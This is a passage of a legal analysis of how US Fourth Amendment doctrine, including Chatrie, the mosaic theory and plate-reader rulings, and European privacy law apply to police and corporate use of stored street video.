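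| Frequency | Every 7 seconds while moving | About 101 times a day | About 720 times a day |
| Period obtained | 28 days | 127 days | 2 hours |

The government's main argument was that two hours was too short to matter. It wanted what Kagan called a grace period, during which police could look at location data without this counting as a search. She answered that even a short period can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer. The facts of the case supported her point, because the data for three of the nine users showed journeys to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital, according to Jackson's concurring opinion.

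Kagan's broader answer was that the amount of information has never determined whether something is a search. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house, and the recordings in *Katz* were a search even though they lasted only 18 minutes. She also raised practical problems much like Kerr's. She asked whether, under a six-hour limit, an officer could request the data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

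The part of the opinion most relevant to video concerns the database from which the police took two hours of data. Kagan wrote that a time limit does little to restrain officers when they can choose, in hindsight, whichever hours they like from an "all-encompassing database". The threat, in her view, comes from the government's ability to look up anyone's movements at any time. She called this a "virtual panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which unseen guards could watch every inmate.

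*Knotts* didn't help the government either. Kagan wrote that the beeper was rudimentary and that the Court had warned in 1983 that more sweeping technology might need another rule. She also called it "crucial" to that decision that the surveillance had stayed on public roads, where the car was always in plain view. Location History, by contrast, follows people indoors. The government conceded that tracking someone into a home would probably be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that whether police are conducting a search cannot depend on what they find, because they cannot know that in advance.

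The government also invoked the third-party doctrine, arguing that Chatrie had chosen to turn Location History on and that most Google users did not. Kagan noted that Google prompted people repeatedly, warned Android users that their phones might not "work correctly" without it, and did not explain in the prompt how often it would record their location. She wrote that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in. If opting in were enough to lose protection, people would also lose it for emails and photographs stored online.

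Gorsuch would abandon both the *Katz* test and the third-party doctrine. He asked whether the data were among Chatrie's "effects", a word in the Fourth Amendment that he reads as personal property. Google's terms called the data the user's information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete them. Gorsuch argued that people don't give up their property by leaving it with someone else, any more than they give away a car by handing the keys to a valet. He also asked the majority why obtaining two hours of data is a search if an officer could follow Chatrie for two hours without conducting one.

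The majority's best answer is that the officer has to decide whom to follow before the robbery. With the database, the police could wait until afterwards and look back at everyone who had been nearby.

Alito, whose opinion in *Jones* had helped launch the mosaic theory, thought two hours was plainly too short. He argued that the circle centred on a credit union, a public place, and that Chatrie had shared his location voluntarily. He also rejected Gorsuch's property argument, because Google had given the police a summary of historical facts and nobody owns the fact that he was at a credit union. In Alito's view, the majority had discarded every limit that made *Carpenter* narrow. He asked why phone locations should now be protected when bank records, which can show just as many visits to clinics and bars, still are not. Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but agreed that Chatrie had no reasonable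 expectation of privacy in data he had voluntarily disclosed about his public movements.

Alito's dissent partly addressed whether the Court should have taken the case. In July 2025 Google had moved Location History onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. Chatrie himself may not benefit from the ruling. Courts can admit evidence that police obtained in reasonable reliance on a defective warrant, and the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that this exception will almost certainly apply to him.

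### From the amount taken to the reach of the store

Stevens & Lee, an American law firm, suggests in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* that the ruling may be the "practical end" of the mosaic theory. If obtaining two hours of data is a search, courts have little reason to ask whether obtaining two days or two weeks of it would be. This seems right for phone location data. The majority treated the technique as always a search instead of counting days, as Kerr had recommended in 2012 if courts were to expand protection. But Kerr had argued against that result here. In his *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), he wrote that obtaining the records was probably not a search of Chatrie's papers. He later called the opinion "surprising" and "expansive" in Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*.

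But aggregation remains part of the reasoning. In Wilson's terms, the majority still asked what the data could reveal in aggregate, but no longer asked whether the police had taken enough of it to reveal that. The defence lawyers' association NACDL, which litigated the case, relies on this in its practice advisory, *Chatrie v. United States*. It argues that time limits do not protect people when police can choose from a database that covers everyone, and that the same reasoning should require warrants for licence plate data. This is an advocate's reading, though the passage on the "all-encompassing database" supports it. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* reads the decision more cautiously, as a modest extension of *Carpenter* that removed its time limit and left the scope of the third-party doctrine unsettled.

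The choice between these readings matters a lot for stored video. Suppose a city keeps a year of footage from 1,400 cameras, about as many as Dubuque has. The police request half an hour of footage from one camera outside a robbed shop, and they also use software to find every appearance of a particular woman in a red coat.

A court that still considers how much information was taken would probably not treat the half-hour clip as a search. The hunt for the red coat might count as one, depending on how many sightings it produced and how much they revealed. Eleven glimpses of the woman on her way to work might not be enough, but a year of visits to the same clinic probably would be. The court would again face all of Kerr's questions about grouping, including whether sightings by 11 cameras are one act or 11.

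A court that looks at the reach of the whole archive would ask how much of the city the cameras cover, how long the footage lasts and whether the police can search it by person. If the archive amounts to a record of nearly everyone's movements, even the half-hour clip might need a warrant, while the same clip from a shopkeeper's own recorder would not. The justification for treating them differently, even though the pictures could be identical, is that the police could have taken any other half-hour, of anyone else, from the city's archive. This approach would also make software part of the legal question, because better tools for finding people let the police learn more from footage they already have. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* notes that such tools can be added to any digital camera system.

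If *Chatrie* has ended the mosaic theory altogether, a court would have to treat all street video the same way. Treating it like Location History would require a warrant even for the shopkeeper's recording, which is hard to reconcile with what *Carpenter* said about security cameras. The year-long hunt for the red coat would go unregulated if the court instead treated street video like the view of the car in *Knotts*.

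The public-roads distinction makes that last outcome possible. Much of Kagan's reasoning depends on phones entering private places, but a street camera records only people in public. A government lawyer could argue that a camera network is equivalent to a very large number of officers standing on corners. Yet Jones's car was also on public roads, and in both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* the Court approved of the view of five justices that tracking it for a month invaded his privacy. NACDL adds that a right to privacy inside a building means little if the police can record everyone who goes in and out. The mosaic theory may therefore still be needed for cameras, even though phone users no longer need it. When each observation is of something public, the argument for protection still has to rest on what the observations reveal together, or on what the archive makes it possible to find.

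The other opinions offer bystanders less. Gorsuch's approach protected Chatrie because he had rights over his data, but the woman in the red coat has no agreement with the city and usually can't edit or delete its footage. Alito would still require a warrant for a week or more of sensitive location data that people had not chosen to share. She might show more easily than Chatrie did that she had not chosen to share hers, since she never switched anything on. For the same reason, the third-party doctrine fits her badly, although the statement in *Knotts* that people in public convey their movements to "anyone who wanted to look" could still leave her without protection.

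A private company that trains a model on the footage for its own purposes is still not conducting a search. Training matters here because it encourages the company to keep a large, searchable archive that the police might later obtain. The size of that archive could decide the case under a test based on the archive's reach, but it would hardly matter under a test based on how much the police take.

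The search in *Chatrie* also took place at an obvious moment, when the data passed from Google to the police. A police force that runs its own cameras already has the footage. Coin Center's *Flock is different* distinguishes between photographing every passing vehicle, keeping the records, receiving alerts and searching the database, and suggests that the constitutional answer may not be the same for all of them. Kerr asked in 2012 which of these stages the mosaic theory would regulate, and *Chatrie* does not settle that question for cameras that the police operate themselves.

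## Applying the mosaic theory to cameras and to private footage

Police have long watched suspects' homes with cameras mounted on utility poles. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), federal agents used three such cameras to watch Travis Tuggle, whom they suspected of dealing methamphetamine from his house in Mattoon, Illinois. The cameras recorded day and night for about 18 months. Agents could pan and zoom them remotely, and counted more than 100 suspected drug deliveries in the footage.

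The Seventh Circuit held that recording the front of Tuggle's house was not a search. Anyone on the street could see it, and the judges declined to consider 18 months of lawful observation as a whole because the Supreme Court had not required lower courts to use the mosaic theory. They also doubted that the theory would have helped Tuggle. The cameras showed who came and went at one address but couldn't follow anyone out of the frame, and the agents had to choose their target before they could record anything. Still, the judges worried that the *Katz* test will protect less and less if people expect less privacy as cameras spread.

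Other courts have found the question harder. In 2020 Massachusetts's highest court held that filming suspects' homes for months was a search under the state constitution. Two years later the First Circuit's judges split evenly on whether police had conducted a search by filming a house in Springfield, Massachusetts, for eight months.

A pole camera can record a household's habits in detail, including who stays the night, but miss a visit to a clinic across town. In *Maynard*, Ginsburg argued that a series of observations reveals more than each one does. That argument applies both to habits at one place and to movements between places, but the Seventh Circuit gave weight only to the movements. In its view, a mosaic requires observations from many places as well as over many days.

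### From one house to a whole city

In 2020 a contractor for Baltimore's police began flying planes over the city with cameras that took a picture every second. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia said the cameras covered about 90 per cent of Baltimore for an estimated 12 hours a day. People and cars appeared as blurred dots, and the contractor kept the images for 45 days.

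In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a closely divided Fourth Circuit held that looking at these images was a search. Police could start with a dot at a crime scene, follow it backwards and forwards in time, and use other information to work out who it was. The planes didn't fly at night, and bad weather sometimes grounded them during the day, but the majority thought the record was still detailed enough to reveal people's habits. The majority objected to a "retrospective database of everyone's movements", though it accepted that people expect security cameras on city streets.

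The Baltimore images contained no recognisable faces, and neither does training footage in which a developer has blurred every face. If the developer's cameras cover enough of a city, police could still use that footage to follow a figure from a crime scene to a front door. Blurring makes it harder to identify someone from a single picture, but it does much less to prevent identification from a route that ends at the person's home.

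Licence plate readers fall between these two cases, since they cover many places but record each car only briefly. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), Massachusetts's highest court considered police use of four cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod to track a suspected heroin dealer's trips on and off the Cape. The court explicitly adopted the mosaic approach and said that enough cameras in enough places would invade a reasonable expectation of privacy. It held that these four did not, because they showed only when the suspect crossed a bridge.

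### Norfolk's 176 cameras

Norfolk, Virginia, has 176 Flock cameras, and two residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued to stop the city from using them without warrants. The cameras photograph nearly every car that passes in one direction. Police can search the pictures by plate or by features such as colour, roof racks and bumper stickers. They can also see data from another 43 cameras in the city, which private owners share with them.

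Federal judge Mark Davis ruled for the city in January 2026, without a trial. He first separated photographing cars and storing the images from searching the database. Schmidt and Arrington could challenge the photographing and storage because the cameras kept photographing their cars, but they could not challenge the searches because, outside the lawsuit, police had never looked them up and had given no sign that they would. Davis noted that unexamined photographs reveal nothing about anyone's movements. That might have ended the case, but he went on to consider what a search of the database could reveal.

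Davis concluded that Norfolk's camera system could not reveal "the whole" of anyone's movements, the phrase the Supreme Court had used in *Carpenter*. Norfolk covers 66 square miles, and its cameras stand in 75 clusters, mostly at busy junctions and near motorway ramps. Davis compared the system to the Baltimore images covered by a black sheet of paper with 75 holes punched in it. The cameras photographed the two residents' cars about 475 and 325 times in four and a half months. On days when they caught a car more than once, the sightings were on average 2.5 to 3.5 miles and 45 to 50 minutes apart.

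Schmidt and Arrington argued that police could fill the gaps with other evidence, as Baltimore's police had done to identify the people who appeared as dots. Davis rejected this "jigsaw" theory. He reasoned that Baltimore's planes recorded the route themselves, so police needed other evidence only to identify the person. In Norfolk, police would also have to reconstruct the route, perhaps by following the driver or collecting doorbell footage. The more of this they had to do, the less the cameras themselves could count as tracking anyone.

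Davis's distinction works for a single system, but it allows a city to run several systems with different gaps in coverage. If plate readers cover the junctions, doorbells the side streets and robotaxis the roads between, each may fall short of being a search by itself, although together they could record most of a journey. Kerr's questions about grouping apply here too, and Davis answered them by refusing to group.

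The judge limited his ruling to the cameras Norfolk had then. He asked whether plate readers had become too intrusive in Norfolk and answered "not today". If a city had a camera on every corner, he wrote, the outcome might be closer to *Jones*.

Three months later Virginia's court of appeals reached the same result on much thinner facts. Norfolk detectives investigating a series of burglaries had petrol station footage of a man cashing in a stolen lottery ticket. The footage also showed a white BMW with black rims, but not its plate. According to *Robinson v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (Beales, 2026), a detective searched the Flock database for the make and model within a two-hour window and found one picture of the car. Judge Randolph Beales held that the owner had no reasonable expectation of privacy in what his car looked like on a public street. The detective could not remember how many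 other white BMWs the search had returned. Like the geofence in *Chatrie*, the search began with no suspect and brought up other drivers who had only passed a camera.

### The split since *Chatrie*

*Chatrie* weakened the reasoning behind these rulings because it set no minimum amount of data. Kerr, writing in Reason, expected it to prompt courts to reconsider plate readers, but the first court he knew of to do so reached the same result as earlier courts. In *United States v. Riley*, decided in September, police investigating two kidnappings had checked Flock camera records from two Californian cities and obtained four photographs from each city. Judge Virginia Phillips held that this was not a Fourth Amendment search, since eight photographs could not show the defendant's complete route, let alone his religion or politics.

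On 1 October, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma ruled the other way in *United States v. Kyle*. A Tulsa County deputy, Freddie Alaniz, noticed Melisa Kyle's car because it had California plates. Constantin (2026), in *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*, reports that Alaniz looked the car up in Flock's network and found that it had made a short trip to the California-Arizona border and back. He stopped Kyle for driving too close to another car, told her that short trips to California usually meant drug trafficking, and held her until a police dog arrived. Officers found methamphetamine. Hill suppressed the evidence and called Flock's system "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance".

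The search had given Alaniz more than 50 sightings of the car over a month, in several states. Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) recounts Hill's reasoning that people might expect a friend to mention seeing them near a shop, but would not expect someone to produce a photographic log of everywhere their car had been for 30 days. She answered the argument that roads are public by writing that the Supreme Court had protected phone records even though people also carry their phones in public. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Hill cited *Chatrie* repeatedly. Hill acknowledged that plate readers record less detail than phones do.

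Hill's ruling binds no other court, and three other federal courts in Oklahoma had reached the opposite conclusion. It may also be a less secure precedent than it appears. She held separately that Alaniz had detained Kyle for too long, so an appeals court might be able to uphold the suppression without deciding whether Alaniz needed a warrant to search Flock.

In late November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning. The defendant, accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex, had relied on *Kyle*. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) quotes Lewis as writing that a plate reader gives only "a snapshot of the suspect's location at a discrete time". Hill had worried that the growing network could become like a fleet of drones over a city. Lewis replied that judges must decide on the facts they have and may not speculate about what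 Flock will be able to do later.

Observers disagree about which way the courts are moving. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argues that recent federal and state cases suggest plate readers are unconstitutional. Sullum, in Reason, counts *Kyle* as an exception to challengers' almost uniform run of defeats and notes that a Californian judge dismissed a state constitutional challenge to San Jose's cameras the next day. Sullum is right about the number of rulings, but most came before the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*, which weakened the authority of cases that relied on how little data police obtained. *Riley* and the Alabama ruling are better evidence for the police because both came after *Chatrie*.

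Appeals courts will probably settle more than these trial judges can. The Norfolk residents' appeal, No. 26-1227, was still pending in the Fourth Circuit in early October. Their *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Institute for Justice, 2026) relies on three features of the surveillance in *Carpenter*: it could reveal intimate habits, it cost far less than following people, and it let police reconstruct people's past movements. The Fourth Circuit must follow its own Baltimore decision unless it can distinguish Norfolk's cameras. It has also scheduled argument in *Chatrie*, which the Supreme Court sent back, according to *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (Mealey's, 2026).

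The Eleventh Circuit heard *United States v. Slaybaugh*, an appeal from a decision by Lewis, on 29 July and had not ruled by mid-September. The *Brief of Amici Curiae State of Georgia and 15 Other States* (Office of the Georgia Attorney General, 2026) asks the court to side with the police. The Fifth Circuit has held that using a plate reader is not a search, in an opinion by Smith (2026), but it ruled in March, before *Chatrie*.

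### Can the number of sightings explain the results?

Judges who reject these challenges often say that plate readers photograph a car too rarely to track it. Davis calculated that the phone records in *Carpenter* contained 30 to 50 times as many observations a day as Norfolk's cameras made of the two residents. If frequency decides whether surveillance is a search, the cases in which courts find a search should be the ones with more sightings a day.

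The table compares six cases. In *United States v. Martin*, a case about Flock cameras in Richmond, Virginia, police obtained three pictures of the defendant's car taken over 30 days. In *United States v. Bowers*, a Pennsylvania case, they obtained 106 sightings over four and a half months. The *Bowers* figure comes from a tally of earlier cases in *United States v. Sturdivant*, an Ohio ruling excerpted in *N.D.Ohio* on FourthAmendment.com.

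| Case | Observations | Approximate daily rate | Did the court find a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chatrie* | One about every two minutes | 720 | Yes |
| *Carpenter* | 12,898 over 127 days | 101 | Yes |
| *Schmidt*, the more photographed car | 475 in 4.5 months | 3.5 | No |
| *Kyle* | More than 50 in a month | 1.7 | Yes |
| *Bowers* | 106 in 4.5 months | 0.8 | No |
| *Martin* | 3 in 30 days | 0.1 | No |

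Phones record a person's location more often than plate readers do, but frequency cannot explain why plate reader cases have had different outcomes. Norfolk's cameras recorded one resident's car about twice as often each day as Flock's network recorded Kyle's, yet only Kyle won. *Tuggle* is a more extreme exception. Three cameras recorded the defendant's home continuously for 18 months, and the Seventh Circuit still found no search.

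Daily rates are also a poor measure of what police learned. At one record every two minutes, a phone lying on a bedside table for eight hours produces 240 records, all showing the same location. An investigator learns more from them than from one sighting, but not nearly 240 times as much. A car that passes the same junction every morning adds little to a Norfolk log after the first week, while a few dozen sightings across several states can outline an entire trip.

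The total number of observations is no more useful. The two hours of data in *Chatrie* included only about 60 points for each user, and Alaniz received nearly as many sightings of Kyle. The Norfolk cameras recorded one car 475 times, though over a much longer period.

Video makes observations even harder to count. If a camera records a woman for ten seconds at 25 frames a second, a court could count one observation or 250, and neither number indicates whether police can find her on the next street.

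Two other differences explain more. The Norfolk residents challenged a system that nobody had used to look for them, while Alaniz had searched for Kyle. The Norfolk case also concerned one city's cameras, whereas the deputy searched a national network. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* puts Flock's network at about 120,000 cameras, nearly 700 times as many as Norfolk's police operate. Part of the disagreement between Lewis and Hill is about the law, which these differences don't explain. Lewis considered what each camera recorded, while Hill considered what police could find by searching all of them.

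Flock Safety argues for focusing on the individual camera. Its *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* contrasts plate readers with the far denser phone records in *Carpenter* and notes that the Court did not question conventional cameras. It also cites a Washington appeals court that rejected a comparison with phone and GPS tracking. On this view, a plate reader does what an officer with a notebook could do at the same junction.

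Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University who studies police technology, told Smalley that Hill had treated plate readers as a tracking system rather than "a fancy camera that catches numbers and letters". The way police use the linked databases supports Hill's position. Sanders reports that in May 2025 authorities in Texas searched 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who, they said, had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared she was bleeding to death. Whatever the reason, officers in one county could look for her in states where abortion is legal. Officers standing on corners with notebooks could not have done this, because each would know about only one junction.

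Flock is right that many searches return only a few pictures, and a rule based on the whole network would require a warrant even for those. But *Chatrie* weakened that objection. Even before that decision, the judge in *United States v. Sturdivant*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, had called the question "close and difficult". He ruled for the police but thought the amount of plate-reader evidence was a "qualitative leap" from that in most earlier cases.

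### When a company holds the footage

Norfolk's police chose where to put their cameras, but a company that gathers street video to train a model decides for itself where to record. The Fourth Amendment does not apply to the company unless it acts on the government's behalf. A robotaxi company could become the government's agent if an officer asks it to send a car past a suspect's house every hour, though probably not if its cars were already driving past.

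Robotaxi footage also fits badly with Davis's image of a sheet with holes in it. The gaps between plate readers stay in the same places, so a driver can avoid the cameras and a judge can measure what they miss. The gaps in robotaxi footage move with the cars, so a street that no car filmed on Monday morning may appear in the footage of four cars that afternoon. Depending on the size of the fleet, police could have a poor record of any particular person but a fair chance of finding footage of any particular incident.

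The simplest way for police to obtain footage is to ask for it. For several years they could post public requests for video in the neighbourhood app of Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company. Ring closed that tool in January 2024 and later introduced another with Axon, a police equipment company. A resident who agrees to share a clip from her front door is much like a shopkeeper who hands over a recording, so a court is unlikely to call the sharing a search. Amazon has also released footage without asking the camera's owner. In July 2022 it told Senator Edward Markey that it had done so 11 times that year, in response to police requests it judged to be emergencies.

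*Chatrie* might apply when a company voluntarily gives police footage, if the company holds an archive covering much of a city. The majority protected Chatrie's expectation of privacy, not Google's, so it is hard to see why a company could waive it for him. But Google had produced the data under a warrant, not voluntarily. The government could argue that a company sharing its own recordings is no different from a witness telling police what he saw. That argument is strong for one clip of a collision but weak for a month of footage that police can search for a person in a red coat.

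A subpoena orders a company to produce records, and police usually don't have to show probable cause to get one. It is enough for ordinary business records, but the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter* that police could not use a similar order to obtain protected location records. For the same reason, a subpoena would not be enough to obtain street footage if the footage qualifies as a record of people's movements, but police could use one if it is only a collection of security videos. A company that refuses informal requests may still have to comply with a subpoena, so its privacy policy gives bystanders limited protection.

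Police have used warrants to obtain robotaxi footage. While investigating the killing of an Uber driver in 2021, San Francisco detectives noticed in other recordings that Waymo cars had passed through the area. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that they obtained a warrant for hours of footage the cars had recorded that morning. Police may seek a warrant because the company insists on one or to protect the evidence from a later challenge, so the warrant does not prove that the Constitution required one.

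A warrant also has to be specific. An order for everything that every robotaxi filmed near a murder scene would cover everyone nearby, much like a geofence warrant. Smalley reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi relied on *Chatrie* to hold that warrants for tower dumps were unconstitutionally general. The same objection could apply to a large fleet's footage, but it is weaker for a single car that stopped beside the victim, since police can explain why its cameras probably recorded the crime.

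A warrant for doorbell footage can also cover indoor cameras. In 2022 police in Hamilton, Ohio, were investigating a neighbour of Michael Larkin. Larkin, who was not a suspect, had more than 20 Ring cameras at his home and business, and he gave the police some footage. They then served Ring with a warrant that covered all his cameras, including those indoors. A judge had approved the warrant, even though Larkin's claim to privacy in the indoor video was much stronger than a passer-by's claim to privacy on the pavement.

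Under a shared-access arrangement, police do not need to ask for each recording. The owners of Norfolk's 43 private Flock cameras agree once, and officers can then search the images whenever they like. If a court holds that a Fourth Amendment search occurs when police receive the footage, it may struggle to say when that happens. Treating the officer's query as the search avoids this problem and fits Davis's second step. It also makes the owner's consent less important than how much officers can search through the same system.

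Police can also buy records of people's movements. In 2018 Immigration and Customs Enforcement bought access to a commercial database with billions of plate records, many of them collected by private companies. A government lawyer could argue that this is not a search, because the seller was free to sell and the agency did only what any customer could. According to the Supreme Court's official summary of *Chatrie*, which is not part of the opinion, officers conducted a search when they "acquired" the location data, and buying data is a way of acquiring it. But nobody in that case had bought the data, so the justices did not have to decide whether a sale makes a difference. The better argument against an exception for purchases is that, if police need a warrant to demand a record of someone's movements, the exception would let them avoid that requirement by paying for the same record.

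That argument is weaker when anyone, including the police, can download the footage, as is true of some datasets that developers use to train models. A bystander would find it very hard to claim a reasonable expectation that officers won't look at public footage, even if she never agreed to its release. Lawyers for the police could cite the sentence from *Knotts* about "anyone who wanted to look", which would be literally true in this case.

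A bystander filmed by a company would also have a harder time bringing a claim than Schmidt and Arrington, who could challenge the photographing because the city did it. The Fourth Amendment gives her no claim against the company's filming, and to challenge a police search of the footage, she has to show that police searched for her or probably will. A defendant may learn of a search when prosecutors disclose their evidence, but a bystander whom officers looked up and then ignored may never find out.

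## European law on filming people in public

In the European Union, a bystander has rights against a company as soon as its camera records her, whether or not the police ever see the footage. The company needs a legal basis for filming her, must tell her about the camera, and must usually give her a copy if she asks while it still has the recording. She does not have to prove that the company invaded her seclusion or published anything.

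These rights come from two sources. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries including the United Kingdom, gives everyone a right to respect for their private life. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that took effect in 2018, governs almost any handling of personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

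Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and the GDPR both start from the person being recorded. The European Court of Human Rights explained in *Von Hannover v. Germany* (2004) that the main purpose of Article 8 is to let people develop their personality in their relations with others. People do much of this in streets and cafes, and a magazine can interfere with it as easily as the police can. The court therefore requires states to protect people from interference by others as well as to avoid interfering themselves. The GDPR goes further by placing duties directly on companies.

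### Private life on a public street

One night in August 1995, a council camera in Brentwood, England, filmed Geoffrey Peck in the street with a knife, just after he had tried to kill himself. The operator alerted the police, who came to help. The council later used the footage to advertise its cameras, printing stills in its newsletter and giving material to a newspaper and to broadcasters, one of which reached about 350,000 people. Voorhoof (2003), in *European Court of Human Rights*, recounts that neighbours, colleagues, friends and family recognised Peck because his identity was not adequately masked.

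In Article 8 cases, the European Court of Human Rights first decides whether there was an interference with someone's private life, then whether it had a legal basis and a legitimate aim and was proportionate. In *Peck v. the United Kingdom*, the court said that watching a live screen does not in itself interfere with private life, because a guard sees only what passers-by can see, but that a systematic or permanent record may. Peck had not complained about the recording, which may have saved his life, so the court ruled only on the council's disclosure of the footage to the media. The disclosure interfered with his private life because far more people saw him than could have done so on the street, and he could not have foreseen this. The council had a legal basis and a legitimate aim, but the court found the disclosure disproportionate and a violation of Article 8 because the council could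 have asked for his consent, masked his face itself or required the media to promise in writing to mask it.

*Peck* supports a bystander's claim when a council reuses footage of her in a way she could not have expected. It offers weaker support when a developer trains a model on the footage without showing the footage to anyone, because the harm to Peck came from publicity. The judges also accepted that asking for consent may not be feasible when footage shows a crowd.

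*Von Hannover* concerned photographs that privately owned German magazines had published of Caroline von Hannover, a princess of Monaco, shopping, cycling and on a skiing holiday. German courts protected her outside her home only if she had withdrawn to a secluded place. The European Court of Human Rights held that this protection was insufficient because it let photographers follow her almost anywhere else. The decisive test was whether the photographs contributed to a debate of general interest. The court found that they did not, because she had no official function and the photographs showed only her private life.

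The test does not always favour the person in the picture. In *Von Hannover v Germany (No. 2)* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a German court's refusal to ban a holiday photograph of Princess Caroline of Monaco that accompanied a report on her father's illness.

The closest European counterpart to *Jones* is *Uzun v. Germany*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2010. Police suspected Bernhard Uzun and an accomplice of a series of bombings. The two men had found and destroyed earlier transmitters, so in December 1995 investigators built a GPS receiver into the accomplice's car. It recorded the car's position every minute until police arrested the men the following February. A prosecutor had ordered the tracking without asking a judge.

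The court held that the tracking interfered with Uzun's private life, because the authorities had systematically collected data on his movements and used it to work out a pattern. This reasoning resembles the mosaic theory, but the finding has less effect on the outcome. An American court that finds a search will usually require a warrant, whereas the European court went on to consider whether Germany had justified the interference, and decided that it had. German law allowed such tracking only for serious offences and only if other methods were less promising, and a trial court could later exclude the evidence.

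*Uzun* differs from the American cases in two other ways that matter for video. The judges considered GPS tracking less intrusive than watching or listening to someone, because it reveals less about a person's conduct, opinions and feelings, whereas American courts have tended to give location data more protection than camera footage. The judges also said that prosecutors must find out what other surveillance of a suspect is under way before they add GPS tracking. This requirement partly answers Kerr's question about which acts to group together, and does so before the tracking starts.

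### A camera above a shop door

If a shop's camera films part of the pavement without recording sound, the GDPR applies only if the footage contains personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held in 2014 that a person's recorded image is personal data if it makes it possible to identify them. Nobody has to know the person's name. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, applies the same idea to high-altitude recordings in its *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020). Such recordings count as personal data only if someone can link them to a particular person. Baltimore's aerial images might well have met that test, since police could identify people who appeared in them as dots.

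The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data. Here that is the shop, even if another firm maintains the camera for it. If the shop passes footage to a developer that uses it for its own purposes, the developer also becomes a controller and needs its own legal basis.

The GDPR does not apply to a private individual's processing of personal data if it is a purely personal or household activity. The CJEU's *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014) shows that this exemption is narrow. Attackers had repeatedly broken the windows of Ryneš's family home in the Czech Republic, so he fixed a camera under the eaves. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite, and overwrote old footage when the disk was full. After someone fired a catapult at a window, the recording helped police identify two suspects. One of them complained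 to the data protection office, which fined Ryneš, according to the CJEU's *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014).

The judges held that a camera covering even part of a public space points outwards from the owner's private setting, so its use is not purely a household activity. Ryneš therefore had to justify his camera, but the ruling did not make it unlawful. The court noted that protecting his family and property could count in his favour. The case arose under an older directive, but the EDPB applies the ruling to the GDPR. The EDPB still treats a tourist as exempt if they film a holiday and show the video only to friends and family.

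Most private operators rely on legitimate interests, because they cannot get valid consent from everyone who walks past. (A city performing its official tasks cannot use this ground and needs a basis in law instead.) The operator has to pass a three-part test, which the EDPB sets out in some detail:

1. The interest must be real and present. The shop can point to vandalism at neighbouring shops, but national crime figures are not enough.
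2. The filming must be necessary. If better locks or lighting would work as well, the shop should use those. The need to film usually ends at the edge of its property, and it may have to block out the rest of the picture.
3. The interests of the people in the footage must not outweigh the shop's. This depends on how many people the camera records, how large an area it covers, what it reveals and whether they could reasonably expect it.

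The EDPB thinks a bank customer may expect a camera at a cash machine, while people in parks and at restaurant tables can expect not to be monitored. An operator cannot lower people's reasonable expectations of privacy just by putting up a sign about its camera. But this rule may not prevent the slow decline in expectations that worried the judges in *Tuggle*, because the test still depends on what an objective observer would expect.

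People can also object to the filming because of their particular situation, and the operator must then stop processing their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. According to the EDPB, an operator without such grounds may lawfully film identifiable people only if it can stop the camera at once on request, or if it films a restricted area and gets each person's approval before they enter. The second option does not cover areas that citizens are entitled to enter, so an operator filming a pavement needs either compelling grounds or a way to stop the camera at once on request.

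A shop may keep footage only as long as the purpose of recording requires. The EDPB considers 24 hours sufficient in an ordinary case, because a small shopkeeper would normally notice vandalism the same day. The longer operators keep footage, the stronger their reasons must be, especially beyond 72 hours. The EDPB's *Video devices & data protection* (2026), a summary published in April, still recommends keeping footage for a few days. These limits leave little footage for a developer who wants months of street video, unless the reuse has its own justification.

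A bystander can ask the operator for a copy of the footage before it is deleted. The EDPB gives the example of a shopping centre with 30,000 visitors a day, where the person asking should say when they passed the camera, to within about an hour. The operator may have to blur everyone else before handing over the copy.

The shop also needs a legal ground to give footage to the police. A national law that requires it to cooperate is enough. If it volunteers a recording, it usually needs a reasonable suspicion that someone has committed a crime. Under the American third-party doctrine, by contrast, a company's reasons for sharing hardly matter.

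### Notice, and the inspectors' body cameras

The EDPB recommends giving notice in two layers. The first is a sign at about eye level, placed where people see it before they enter the filmed area. It should state who is filming, why, what rights people have, and anything that would surprise them, such as sending the footage outside the EU. The second layer can give the remaining details on a website or an information sheet.

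A dispute in Stockholm tested whether operators could give this information later. The city's public transport company, SL, gave ticket inspectors body cameras that recorded continuously. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information* (2026), the cameras overwrote the footage after one minute unless an inspector saved it. Sweden's regulator fined SL, partly for giving passengers too little information.

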